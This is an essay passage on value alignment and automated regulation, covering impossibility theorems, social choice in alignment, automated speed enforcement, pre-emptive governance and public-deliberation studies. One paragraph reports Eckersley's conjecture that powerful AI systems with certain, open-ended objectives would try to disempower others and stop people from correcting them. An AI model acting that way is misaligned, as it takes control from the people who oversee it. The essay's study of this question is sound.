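Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, cites results by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues on such conflicts in fairness. He is less worried by Arrow, whose assumptions he thinks may not apply to AI systems. His main concern is population ethics, the study of which populations are better when the number of people can vary. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that several plausible principles in this field cannot all be true. One of his theorems works roughly as follows, on a scale where a life at zero is only just not worth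 living (the numbers are invented):

1. Start with 1,000 people with excellent lives, at 100. Raise them to 101 and add a million people at 1, whose lives are barely worth living. This seems no worse, because the original people gain and the newcomers have lives worth having.
2. Put all 1,001,000 people at 2 instead. A few people lose a great deal, but a million gain and everyone is equal, so this seems at least as good.
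3. Raise everyone to 3. This is better.
4. But the 1,000 excellent lives seemed at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, including these.

The first three steps imply that the last population is better than the first, but the fourth implies that it is not. Few regulators decide how many people will exist, but Eckersley's examples include software that allocates doctors' time and so has to trade off life span, quality of life and fertility. He thinks similar cycles are likely among other goods, such as freedom and knowledge, and that population ethics has more theorems simply because researchers have studied wellbeing mathematically for longer. The parole board's problem gives this conjecture some support.

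One of the five responses Eckersley considers is that today's systems are too small for such paradoxes to matter. He replies that the same tensions already affect bureaucratic decisions, and that officials may not question the software. Another response is to have a system learn its objective from people's judgements. This doesn't help if the system still has to rank everything, because the judgements it learns from conflict with each other.

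Another response is to set an exchange rate between the competing goods. Eckersley objects that a rate that seems sensible for today's population may let one good far outweigh the others in a much larger population. He adds that the theorems also apply to more complicated formulas. Philosophers often prefer to give up one of the principles, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to program that choice into a system while people disagree so much about which one to give up.

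He prefers the remaining response, which is to let the system leave some options unranked rather than call them equally good. A person can similarly be torn between two careers without being indifferent between them.

Eckersley proves that leaving a single comparison open is never enough. The town's cycle shows why, if the majorities are treated as constraints on the system. They require "all hours" to rank above "never", "never" above "night", and "night" above "all hours". If the system leaves only the last comparison open, the first two rankings still force it to rank "all hours" above "night", so that comparison is not open. It therefore has to leave at least two comparisons open. The same reasoning works for a cycle of any length.

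In another version, the system gives a probability that one option is better than another. Any complete ranking breaks at least one constraint in a cycle, so the probabilities of breaking each one must add up to at least 1. If the cycle has *n* constraints, at least one of them is broken with probability 1/*n* or more. The town's cycle has three, so that probability is at least a third, however much data the system collects.

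### What to do with options that have no ranking

A regulator that cannot rank its options still has to decide how to proceed. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, search harder for a clearly better option, or treat the options as equally good. A very capable system could also do research to try to break the tie. He admits that none of these is ideal.

Doing nothing is also a choice, because it keeps the limit at 60, as the drivers wanted. Searching harder may turn up a better plan, such as quieter road surfaces, but it takes time. Asking a person doesn't remove the conflict, because a councillor can find it just as hard to resolve, but it returns the decision to someone who has the authority to make it and whom residents can challenge. Asking works best if the system does it rarely.

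Halpern and colleagues describe a more systematic way to choose at random, called "maximal lotteries", which set the odds so that no rival option or lottery has a majority advantage on average. For the town, the odds would be 50 per cent for "all hours", 40 for "never" and 10 for "night". Against "never", for example, "all hours" leads by 10 points half the time and "night" trails by 50 points a tenth of the time, so the average gain and loss are both 5 points and cancel out. This might be a sensible way to choose a chatbot's answers to a divisive question. It is harder to defend as a way of making law, for much the same reason as drawing a councillor's slip from a hat. Drawing lots to decide which of two identical speeders to fine would be even worse.

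Eckersley also conjectures that powerful systems whose objectives are open-ended and certain will nearly always try to disempower others, while systems with uncertain objectives will generally do so only to agents that threaten a wide range of goals. If he is right, this is another reason to leave some options unranked, because the regulator would be less likely to stop people from correcting it. But he offers no proof, and a system that is uncertain about values could still do a lot of damage by getting facts wrong.

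### How far the theorems reach

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) claims Arrow showed that no definition of society's best interest can be coherent, fair and non-dictatorial. The political scientist William Riker drew a similar lesson about democracy in 1982, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Both readings go beyond the theorem, which shows only that no rule based solely on rankings can meet all five conditions.

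Elections and city councils also have to combine conflicting preferences, so if the theorem made automated regulation hopeless, it would make them hopeless too. Eckersley applies his argument to "rigidly rule-based" bureaucracies as well as to machines. People often manage without a complete ranking. They decide the case in front of them, sometimes inconsistently, and leave other cases undecided. Software that maximises a single objective can't do this unless its designers allow it to leave options unranked, so the theorems do count against software that must rank every option.

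Several ways around the theorems also remain, each with a drawback. One is to use information that rankings leave out, such as the strength of people's preferences. Regulators routinely compare this strength across people, though Arrow thought such comparisons made no sense, and weighting the votes on the power plants by harm depends on them. The drawback is that people can exaggerate. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of three people who would honestly rate an output 3, 6 and 6. The first can pull the average down from 5 to 4 by reporting a 0. If the system uses the median, the result stays at 6 and lying gains her nothing, but the median also ignores how strongly she objects.

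Another way out is to weaken independence, which Conitzer and colleagues regard as the general lesson of the research that followed Arrow. Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, argues that the condition is unjustifiably strong and that a suitable change to it removes the impossibility. This argument has some merit, because a resident who ranks "night" between "all hours" and "never" has given some evidence that she cares about the difference between them, and a rule that satisfies independence cannot use that evidence. But a rule that does use it may be easier to manipulate. Borda is such a rule, and it is the one that the three night limits upset.

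Preferences may also be less varied than Arrow assumed. Suppose the parents come to think that a night limit is better than nothing. "Night" then beats "never" by 55 to 45 and "all hours" by 70 to 30, so the cycle disappears. Residents still disagree about which plan is best, but they now all place "night" between the other two and like a plan less the further it is from their favourite. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites evidence from List and colleagues that discussion sometimes shifts people's preferences in this direction. The council might therefore do better to hold a public meeting before commissioning a more sophisticated algorithm.

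Conitzer and colleagues treat social choice theory as a guide to designing AI systems rather than a barrier to building them. They propose, for instance, that a jury rank a model's outputs and that developers combine the rankings by a stated rule before training. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that developers can also build in aims other than maximising total welfare, and illustrates the effects with real people's preferences on matters such as kidney allocation and food charity.

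This approach makes rules easier to compare, but someone still has to choose one. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which Borda, instant runoff and a method called ranked pairs each produce a different winner. Whoever picks the rule after seeing the votes can therefore pick the winner. The council should choose its rule beforehand, by a procedure residents accept, and say which of Arrow's conditions the rule violates.

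The theorems rule out a system that turns any set of residents' rankings into a complete ranking of policies while meeting every condition of fairness the residents might reasonably want. A supplier who promises such a system has either used more information than rankings or dropped a condition, and the council needs to know which before it buys. A system that ranks the options it can and refers the others to the council is still possible.

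## Whether automated enforcement differs from human enforcement

Suppose the council has voted for a 50 km/h limit by a procedure that everyone accepts, and must now choose police officers or cameras to enforce it. Residents disagree about the limit as much as they did before the vote, and the choice of enforcer doesn't change that. If the cameras only apply the law that officers would have applied, rejecting the limit gives a driver no more reason to object to cameras than to officers. The argument from authority would then count against enforcing any contested rule, whether people or machines enforce it.

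Speed cameras may not be applying the same law as police officers, even where the speed limit is the same, because officers miss most speeding drivers and let off some of those they catch.

### The law on the books and the law on the road

In 2003 Chicago tested red-light cameras for 30 days at opposite ends of one avenue. The cameras recorded about 4,500 violations, according to The Wire's *Traffic Cameras in Chicago Disproportionately Ticket Black and Latino Motorists*. That is about 150 a day, and most would probably have gone unpunished without the cameras.

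In an example with invented figures, a driver in the town speeds on 200 trips a year, and the fine is 100 euros. If officers catch one trip in 500, on average she gets a ticket every two and a half years and pays 40 euros a year. If cameras catch every trip, she owes 20,000 euros a year. The average cost of speeding on a trip is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, and the cameras make that chance 500 times as high. To keep the cost the same, the council would have to cut the fine to 20 cents.

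The councillors who voted for the limit may not have had 20,000 euros in mind. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) warn in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* against perfectly enforcing laws whose makers assumed that officials would be lenient. Van Doren's *Automated Regulatory Enforcement* gives the example of a Maryland motorway with a 55 mile-per-hour limit, where anyone who drove that slowly would risk being hit from behind. He suggests that strict laws with limited enforcement might be a kind of "optimal hypocrisy", in which the law's strictness satisfies the activists who wanted it.

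This hypocrisy can help people with different values live under one rule. The parents get a posted limit of 50, and the drivers can usually drive at 57. Each side may have accepted the limit only because it expected this arrangement, so full enforcement would upset an unwritten compromise.

Someone who favours the cameras can reply that if residents want people to drive at 57, they should vote for 57. That would be more honest, but there may be no majority for it. A better reply is that the people a rule protects bear the consequences of the leeway it gives others. When a driver who rejects the limit does 65 past the school, she lives by her own values partly by putting the children on the pavement at risk. On Waldron's view, she should have obeyed the council's decision anyway, so she had no right to the leeway that the cameras remove.

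### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Even a council that wants full enforcement has to decide what counts as a breach. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, Gregory Conti and John Nelson tested how much interpretation speed limits require by asking 52 programmers to automate their enforcement using the same driving data, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). The Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* adds that the data came from a car on an hour-long commute, and that each programmer worked alone on a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets.

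Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks for the task. The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law". They wrote a detailed specification for other programmers, and a computer scientist and a lawyer checked it.

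The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. A hypothetical drive shows how this can happen. A sensor takes one reading a second on a road with a limit of 50, and the driver goes over the limit three times: for two minutes at 52, two minutes at 54 and one minute at 61.

| What the program treats as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above 50 | 300 |
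| Each unbroken stretch above 50 | 3 |
| Each unbroken stretch above 55 | 1 |
| Each unbroken stretch above 50 that lasts more than three minutes | 0 |

A programmer could defend any of these as a way of enforcing a limit of 50. The most literal one may be the least fair, because hills in the experiment pushed the car over the limit even with its cruise control set exactly to it. A program without any tolerance would fine a driver who had done her best to comply. When asked whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one of the programmers said no, and that one would agree only if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

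Students without legal training wrote these programs as a two-week assignment, and a police force would not buy such software. The experiment also did not give 52 police officers the same test, and they might also have disagreed about the drive. It therefore does not show that software is less consistent than people. Once a town picks one program, that program treats every driver's readings the same way, whereas the outcome of a stop by police depends on the officer.

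The result does show that the words "50 km/h" do not define the offence. An officer decides what counts as speeding for one driver at a time, while a programmer decides in advance for everyone. The researchers therefore warned against leaving the coding to outside contractors, since someone with the authority to make rules needs to decide even details that look minor. Automating only clear laws would not avoid the problem, because few laws are clearer than a speed limit.

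Legal training does not remove the gap either. In *Cod(e)ifying The Law*, a successor of sorts to *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, experts in law and in computer science worked alone and in teams to build tools that tell members of the public whether a statute applies to them. In the preliminary results, the lawyers and programmers varied considerably in how they understood their task. The Berkman Klein Center's *Code-ifying the Law* (2024) quotes Ben Green and colleagues' conclusion that the divide between the two disciplines makes translating law into code "fertile ground for errors, misunderstandings, and policy distortions".

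An official can give a language model the statute in plain English instead of translating it first. But the model then has to decide what counts as one offence. Different models may decide this differently, as they did in Du's experiment when users left the choice of rule to them. Two towns that gave the same ordinance to different models might therefore have different speeding laws.

### When nobody can break the rule

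A speed camera catches a driver after she has sped, whereas a speed limiter prevents her from speeding. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) calls this second kind of power "pre-emptive governance", and he thinks political philosophy has paid too little attention to it. One of his examples is Horizons, a virtual world run by Meta. Meta gave each avatar a boundary that others cannot cross, instead of forbidding users to grope each other's avatars.

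Lazar imagines a place called Pre-Emptopolis, where residents spend most of their time online and software shapes all their options in advance. Nobody can steal or hit anyone, and the software blocks messages that break the designers' rules for communication. Lazar uses the example to test what we think justifies power. He does not expect anyone to build such a place, since no software is perfectly secure.

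He writes mainly about systems through which people deal with each other, such as social networks, search engines and chatbots. He leaves out software that only advises an official, such as a program that helps a judge decide on bail. His arguments therefore apply to an automated regulator when it acts on people directly, and much less when an official makes the decision.

Lazar holds that anyone who governs needs the authority to do so, must follow a proper procedure, and must aim at justifiable ends. He argues that automation raises problems for all three requirements. On the third, he asks whether the justification can be neutral between people's different ideas of a good life.

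Most theories of authority are about what gives a state the right to coerce people or a claim to their obedience. In Pre-Emptopolis nobody can disobey and nobody needs to be coerced, but someone still decided what the residents can do, and the residents can ask what gave that person the right. So Lazar thinks the basic question is who has the right to govern, meaning to settle a community's norms, put them into practice and enforce them if necessary. He argues that only the community can give this right, through democratic procedures. Companies sometimes reply that their users have consented. According to MacInnes's *Algorithms and the justification of power*, Lazar answers that daily life now depends on these systems too heavily for most people to leave, and that a platform can also harm people who never use it.

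On this test, it makes little difference whether a machine or an official enforces a rule. A council that voted for speed limiters may have the right to govern the road this way, but a car company that installed them on its own initiative does not.

Procedural limits on power are harder to secure when enforcement is automated. Lazar names five such limits: the governed have some part in writing the rules, and they can see how officials apply them, expect consistent treatment, hold officials to account and, as a last resort, resist. He thinks traditional law supplies some of this by accident, and he compares it with insurance. As long as insurers cannot tell who will fall ill, the lucky subsidise the unlucky, but this fairness would disappear if genetic tests could identify the lucky in advance. Similarly, a state that cannot watch everyone has to publish its laws, because people will not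 keep a rule they have never heard of, and it has to leave them some room to disobey.

A speed limiter works even on a driver who doesn't know the limit. Cameras that catch everyone also depend less on people knowing and accepting the rule. The council can still publish the limit, but it no longer needs to. If the rule differs from person to person, it may not even be clear what the council should publish. Schneier on Security's *AI and Microdirectives* describes a hypothetical government whose AI tells each person, moment by moment, how fast to drive and what they may say. People could still disobey, but they would find it harder to criticise a rule together because each would have their own instructions.

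Lazar values resistance even in a democracy, as a safeguard in case someone captures its institutions. Public disobedience can also win others over, as Frederick Douglass's escape eventually helped to do. When people could break a rule but don't, that is at least weak evidence that they accept it. With limiters in every car, all drivers would keep to 50, and the council could not infer from this what they think of the limit.

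Lazar argues that a law can set outer limits without addressing every choice within them, while software designers have to decide about every option. The town's bylaws may not cover a driver who briefly does 55 to pass a tractor, but her speed limiter either allows this or prevents it. Designers of an online world decide even more, because users can do only what the software makes possible. Lazar thinks that providing an option is closer to endorsing it than failing to forbid it is, so it is hard for designers to claim neutrality.

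### Law can make things impossible too

In a reply to an earlier draft of Lazar's lecture, the philosopher Renée Jørgensen agrees that this power needs justification but doubts that it is special to software. In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, Jørgensen (2023) divides options into two kinds. "Formally social" options, such as marrying, holding a bank account or standing for office, exist only because an institution recognises them. People can pursue "generic" options, such as speaking or selling things, in many ways without anyone's recognition.

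Governments have always been able to remove the first kind of option completely, without cameras or software. Jørgensen notes that American women could not have credit in their own name until 1974. The option did not exist for them, so nobody had to catch women who broke a rule. In 2023 the Italian city of Padua removed mothers who had not given birth from their children's birth certificates. A mother cannot remain the legal parent by quietly disobeying such a decision.

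The second kind is hard to control with either law or software. When the Chinese authorities suppressed criticism in 2022, people stood in the street with blank sheets of paper. Online, they got past the filters with long posts that repeated the words for "good", "yes" and "correct", and readers understood what they meant. Jørgensen concludes that the type of option, rather than the choice between law and software, determines how completely a ruler can control it. In her view, Lazar makes the contrast between law and software look sharper than it is by taking his examples of law from generic options and his examples of software from formally social ones.

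She makes a similar point about neutrality. A platform that enables users to post text hardly endorses every sentence they write. And a city cannot avoid intervening as Lazar's traditional law does, because its benches must have some shape, and a bench with armrests in the middle keeps people from sleeping on it.

Jørgensen is right that much of what worries people about software has long been true of law. But her division does not quite fit the speed limit. Driving fast is a generic option, since no institution has to recognise it, yet a limiter controls it almost perfectly. A machine can measure speed as a single number, whereas a censor's filter has to interpret a blank page. So it also matters how easily a machine can recognise a breach. Better AI could make a difference here, since a filter that could detect irony would be harder for the protesters to evade.

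Jørgensen also concedes that automated censors depend less on the cooperation of ordinary officials, so fewer people can decide not to enforce a rule. This is important for the argument from authority. She adds that people may become more complacent about censorship if a system merely blocks messages than if the police imprison the people who wrote them.

### Discretion is also where favouritism enters

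The discretion that lets an officer excuse a speeding father with a sick child also lets her excuse her brother-in-law and fine a stranger for the same speed. The stranger will probably never find out. A camera does not favor relatives. Zarsky's point that profiling software might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do also applies to traffic stops.

Chicago spread its cameras roughly evenly among neighbourhoods of different racial make-up, but they still ticketed Black and Latino motorists disproportionately. One person quoted by The Wire blamed the design of the streets. Even if a camera applies a rule identically to everyone, more people will break it on a road built for speed than on one built for walking. Because the cameras were consistent, the pattern was at least easier to see than it would have been in thousands of separate decisions by officers.

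Software can also be lenient. Hartzog and colleagues note that red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and the council could set its cameras to ignore anything below 56. This answers part of the worry about full enforcement, and it gives every driver the same leeway instead of favouring those who know an officer. But whoever controls the tolerance can withdraw it from everyone at once. Chicago later expanded its programme by lowering the speed at which cameras issued tickets, without adding any cameras.

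Hartzog and colleagues propose a more general safeguard. They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and suggest that an agency which automates one stage should keep or add inefficiency in another. If cameras detect every speeding car, for example, a person might have to examine each case before a fine goes out. This would preserve mercy and slow the system down, but it would also allow favouritism again, as with the officer and her brother-in-law. A fixed tolerance avoids that problem but doesn't help the father, who was doing 90. The council therefore probably needs both a published tolerance for small breaches, which are common and much alike, and a person's judgement for rare cases that nobody foresaw.

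A language model could in principle judge the rare cases too. It could read the father's explanation and the hospital's records and cancel the fine, so automated enforcement no longer has to be more rigid than human enforcement. Lazar objects to such systems for a different reason. He discusses the first "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic used to train its model Claude, which combined principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service without ranking them, so the model had to weigh them against each other. Lazar argues that people accept discretion from officials because someone authorised them, they have shown themselves trustworthy and they can be punished for abusing it. A model that excuses the father meets none of these conditions by itself. The council could take responsibility for the model's decisions, but it would then need to know what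 they were and be able to reverse them.

### Where the difference is large and where it is small

Automated enforcement differs most from human enforcement when many people break a rule, officials rarely punish them, and a machine can easily measure the breach, as with speeding and jaywalking. Full enforcement makes such a rule much harsher, and the vote that authorised the old rule does not clearly authorise the harsher one. For speeding, a council can fix this by voting again on the limit, the fines, and how far drivers may exceed the limit before being fined.

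A speed limiter goes further than a speed camera because it removes the driver's choice to disobey, and lowering the fine cannot restore that choice. The choice matters most when a rule restricts how people live, speak or worship, and when those who reject the rule may turn out to be right. It matters less when the rule mainly stops people from endangering others. Most citizens would want the police to stop every assault if they could, and a system that did so would take away very little that anyone is entitled to.

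The difference is also smaller for benefits, licences and public contracts. A clerk who refuses someone food stamps prevents her from getting them, just as a program would. Automation does remove the clerks who would find a way to approve a claim, whether out of sympathy or to favour a relative.

Firms are an intermediate case for automated enforcement. A chimney sensor that reports every breach of a pollution limit stops the power plant from cheating undetected, and the people of Eastside would be glad of it. A company also has a weaker claim than a person to live by its own convictions. But if the agency chose a strict limit because it expected to enforce it loosely, enforcing it fully changes the balance between health and cost that the agency had accepted in practice, so the agency ought to reconsider the limit.

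The loss of room to disobey matters least when AI systems police other AI systems. A company that blocks its agents from breaking into other people's computers does not override anybody's conscience. But the loss can matter to the person an agent works for. If a monitor classifies every leak as theft and stops a journalist's agent from downloading leaked documents, she can no longer choose to break a rule that she may have good reason to reject.

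## How much agreement can be reached, and whether acceptance depends on it

Researchers can measure two things that affect how often people will end up in the journalist's position, under an automated regulator whose weights they reject. The first is how far people can agree on a value specification, perhaps with help. The second is whether people who reject a system's values accept the system anyway, as Waldron thinks the losers of a vote should.

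### The Moral Machine

The best-known attempt to measure agreement is the Moral Machine, a website that Rahwan and others launched in June 2016. Visitors see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and choose which of two groups it should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyses 39.61 million of these choices by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas vary nine factors, including how many people are at risk, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they are crossing the road legally. Varying these factors at random let the researchers estimate how much each one affects people's choices.

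Respondents worldwide strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Nearly half a million of them also filled in a survey about themselves. Splitting this group by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion never reversed any preference.

This agreement is real but weaker than the word "strong" suggests. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones, so roughly three choices in four favoured the young. Some of the remaining choices may have depended on other factors, such as who was jaywalking, but many people probably disagreed with the majority.

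Countries also differed in how strongly they held each preference. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a "Southern" cluster made up largely of Latin American countries. People in individualistic cultures cared more about the number of lives saved, and people in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more.

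*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists the project's published scores for four countries. The scale runs from 0, for the country with the weakest preference, to 1, for the country with the strongest. Japan scored 0 for saving more people, which means its preference was the weakest of any country ranked, not that it had no preference.

| Preference | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
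|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing more people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Sparing the young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Sparing people of higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

People who share the same preferences can still reach opposite decisions if they weight those preferences differently. Suppose two countries both want to save more people and to save the young, so they program cars to count three points for each life, plus a bonus for a young one. When a car must choose between two pensioners and a child, it will save the pensioners if its country set the bonus at two points (six points to five), but the child if its country set it at four (seven points to six).

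The sample was self-selected, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat its answers as conclusive evidence of what a society wants. The dilemmas also assumed that the car could identify everyone involved and predict with certainty who would die, and people might choose differently after self-driving cars had actually killed people. A regulator may also have good reason to overrule even a strong preference. For example, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving said in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age.

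### A constitution written by the public

A company can also ask people directly which principles an AI system should follow. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, did this with 1,002 Americans, as *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements.

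The researchers wanted principles with support across different camps, so they used software to sort participants into two groups, A and B, according to how they voted. They then scored each statement *s* by what they call group-aware consensus:

*GAC*(*s*) = *P*(agree | A, *s*) × *P*(agree | B, *s*)

A statement's score is the estimated chance that a random member of one group agrees with it, multiplied by the same estimate for the other group. The cut-off was 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85 per cent of each group supports it. A statement supported by 98 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other would score 0.59 and fail, despite having a majority in both.

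*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would also govern people who disagreed. That description is fair, though the cut-off of 85 per cent was much higher than a bare majority. The researchers chose it because it produced 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic was already using, and not because they thought 85 per cent was enough to bind the rest.

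The participants mostly agreed. On the median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing were 75 percentage points apart. About half the ideas in the public's constitution and Anthropic's own overlapped, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained a model on each constitution. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested and did about as well at mathematics and language.

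The participants were all American, and the researchers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI. The researchers also had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed its constitution.

A more serious limit for anyone designing a regulator is that people voted on each statement separately. The examples that started the process included one that the AI should protect free speech even when content is offensive, and another that it should not say racist or sexist things. A participant could agree with both without saying which matters more. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model, and write that choosing them will need "much more human input and care."

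They also removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not do so. An automated regulator might be able to, and people would then have to agree on which crimes it should report and how sure it should be before reporting them.

### Agreed principles and disputed weights

Other researchers have also found it easy to get agreement on principles. *Apertus* (2025) set out a charter of 11 principles for a Swiss language model and surveyed 163 Swiss residents about it. Agreement with every principle was high, and only 0.3 per cent of responses expressed strong disagreement. One principle was that AI should support fair and constructive group decisions. Few people were likely to object to that, and their agreement gives little idea of how a system should weigh one group's interests against another's.

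People's answers change when following a principle means giving something up. Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, asked Americans to choose between an algorithm that ignored characteristics such as race and a less accurate one that reduced the gaps between groups. Support for the second fell sharply as the loss of accuracy grew. So if a parole board asked residents only whether its software should treat groups fairly, it would learn very little about how many wrong predictions they would accept in return.

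A survey can ask about a threshold directly. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) describes one that asked a nationally representative sample of Finns what rate of false alarms they would consider justifiable when software screens travellers for criminals and terrorists. Hardly anyone objects to catching terrorists, but border officials also need to know what rate of false alarms is acceptable before they can use the software. Among a million innocent travellers, the software would stop 10,000 people at a rate of 1 per cent and 1,000 at 0.1 per cent.

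*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) uses PRISM, a dataset of people's views on how language models should behave, to argue that the pursuit of a single aligned model rests on "an illusion of consensus". It argues that some matters, such as how human a chatbot should seem and what it should refuse to do, are openly controversial. It suggests personalising models, which may work for a chatbot but won't help people who have to share a road. It also calls for fairer and more open procedures for deciding what models do, and a regulator could adopt these.

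But people can sometimes agree on weights too. The American system for allocating donated kidneys used to prioritize patients mainly by time on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant would add. Critics thought this might discriminate against the elderly and neglect urgent cases. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), patients, doctors and others took 20 years and many rounds of consultation to arrive at a formula that weighs ten variables, and practitioners and patient groups widely praised the result.

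Kidney allocation is a narrow problem, and many of those involved had direct experience of it. The example is still evidence against the view that disagreement about numbers is permanent. But a town is unlikely to spend 20 years deciding its speed limit, so the speed of deliberation matters.

### Deliberation with an AI mediator

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system to speed deliberation up, and named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in Britain with 5,734 participants, mostly in groups of five. The system handles a question such as whether to lower the voting age as follows:

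1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each participant would rank them.
3. The system holds a simulated election with these rankings. It uses a voting rule under which near-identical drafts do not split the vote, so it avoids one of the problems that language models create for social choice.
4. Participants rank the best drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
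5. The system revises the statement in the light of the criticisms, and participants vote again.

To compare the system with people, the researchers paid one member of each of 75 groups a bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the person's 56 per cent of the time. This shows that a machine that works in seconds can do about as well as a motivated amateur. It does not show that the system would beat a good professional mediator, because the people it was compared with had some training but were not professionals.

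Participants' views also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement in each group as the difference between the percentages of members on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The average rose by about eight points. One person changing sides in a group of five can raise the score by 40 points, so the average rise was equivalent to about one person in 25 joining the majority. In one cohort, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not change among another set of participants who only read and rated each other's opinions, so the mediation seems to have caused the change.

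Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and the system gave their views that much weight in the first statements and 36 per cent after the criticisms. Opinions still shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60 to 75 per cent. There was no change on Brexit. The researchers had screened the questions to avoid offensive discussions. The system doesn't check facts, so a group with false beliefs may agree on a false statement.

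The most important limitation for a value specification is that people can support the same statement without agreeing on what a regulator should do. Support for raising the minimum wage went from 77 to 85 per cent, but supporters might still disagree about how far to raise it. Tessler and colleagues also note that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, without sharing a single view. That may be a good result for a discussion, but a council could not use such a statement to program a speed-limit system. A harder test would be to ask every group for a figure, such as the hours of travel they would give up to save a life, and check whether the figures converge.

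Some later work questions whether a mediator should aim for agreement at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, since Habermas did not argue that people should structure their discussions to produce consensus. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues that minorities need a voting rule that guarantees them influence in every possible deliberation. This is reasonable, because a system that gives minorities 36 per cent of the weight on average could still ignore the minority in a particular group. Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest that designers could change the voting rule to give minorities more weight, though someone would have to decide how much.

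An AI facilitator also doesn't always leave people more satisfied. In the experiments reported in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups discussed how to allocate money to charity, some with a language model in the conversation and some without. Satisfaction averaged 4.5 in both cases, and participants' sense that others had heard them averaged 4.5 without the model and 4.4 with it. This doesn't contradict the Habermas Machine results, because drafting a statement is a different task from facilitating a live conversation, but it is a reason not to assume those results extend to every kind of discussion.

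### What makes people call a decision fair

If agreement on weights is slow or partial, it matters a lot how people respond to systems whose values they reject. In most experiments, researchers study this indirectly by describing an algorithmic decision, varying one feature of it, and asking participants whether the decision is fair or legitimate.

Whether a decision favours people strongly affects how they judge the AI system that made it. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, showed 929 people an AI system's decisions about allocating resources. The study varied whether the decision favoured the participant and whether the system disclosed little, a moderate amount or a great deal about how it worked. A favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of whether people found the system fair, trusted it, accepted it and intended to use it. *Factors Influencing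 Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) had already reported a strong effect of the outcome in an experiment that randomly assigned decisions to participants. People's judgements could differ from error-rate measures by which the algorithm was fair.

These results make surveys about algorithms hard to interpret. A driver who calls the speed cameras unfair may disagree with the weight the council chose, or she may just have been fined. Her neighbour may call them fair because he hasn't been fined, without knowing the weight.

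The evidence on explanations is mixed. Esch and colleagues expected a moderate amount of transparency to work best, but found evidence against any overall effect of transparency. Henning and Langenbach, in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, found that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer. Both findings can be true, because explaining how a system works is different from giving a reason for a particular decision. A driver who learns how a neural network processes postcodes may still not know why the council thinks her speed was dangerous. Abiri's proposals rely more on reasons than on technical disclosure, so Esch and colleagues' result does not count heavily against them.

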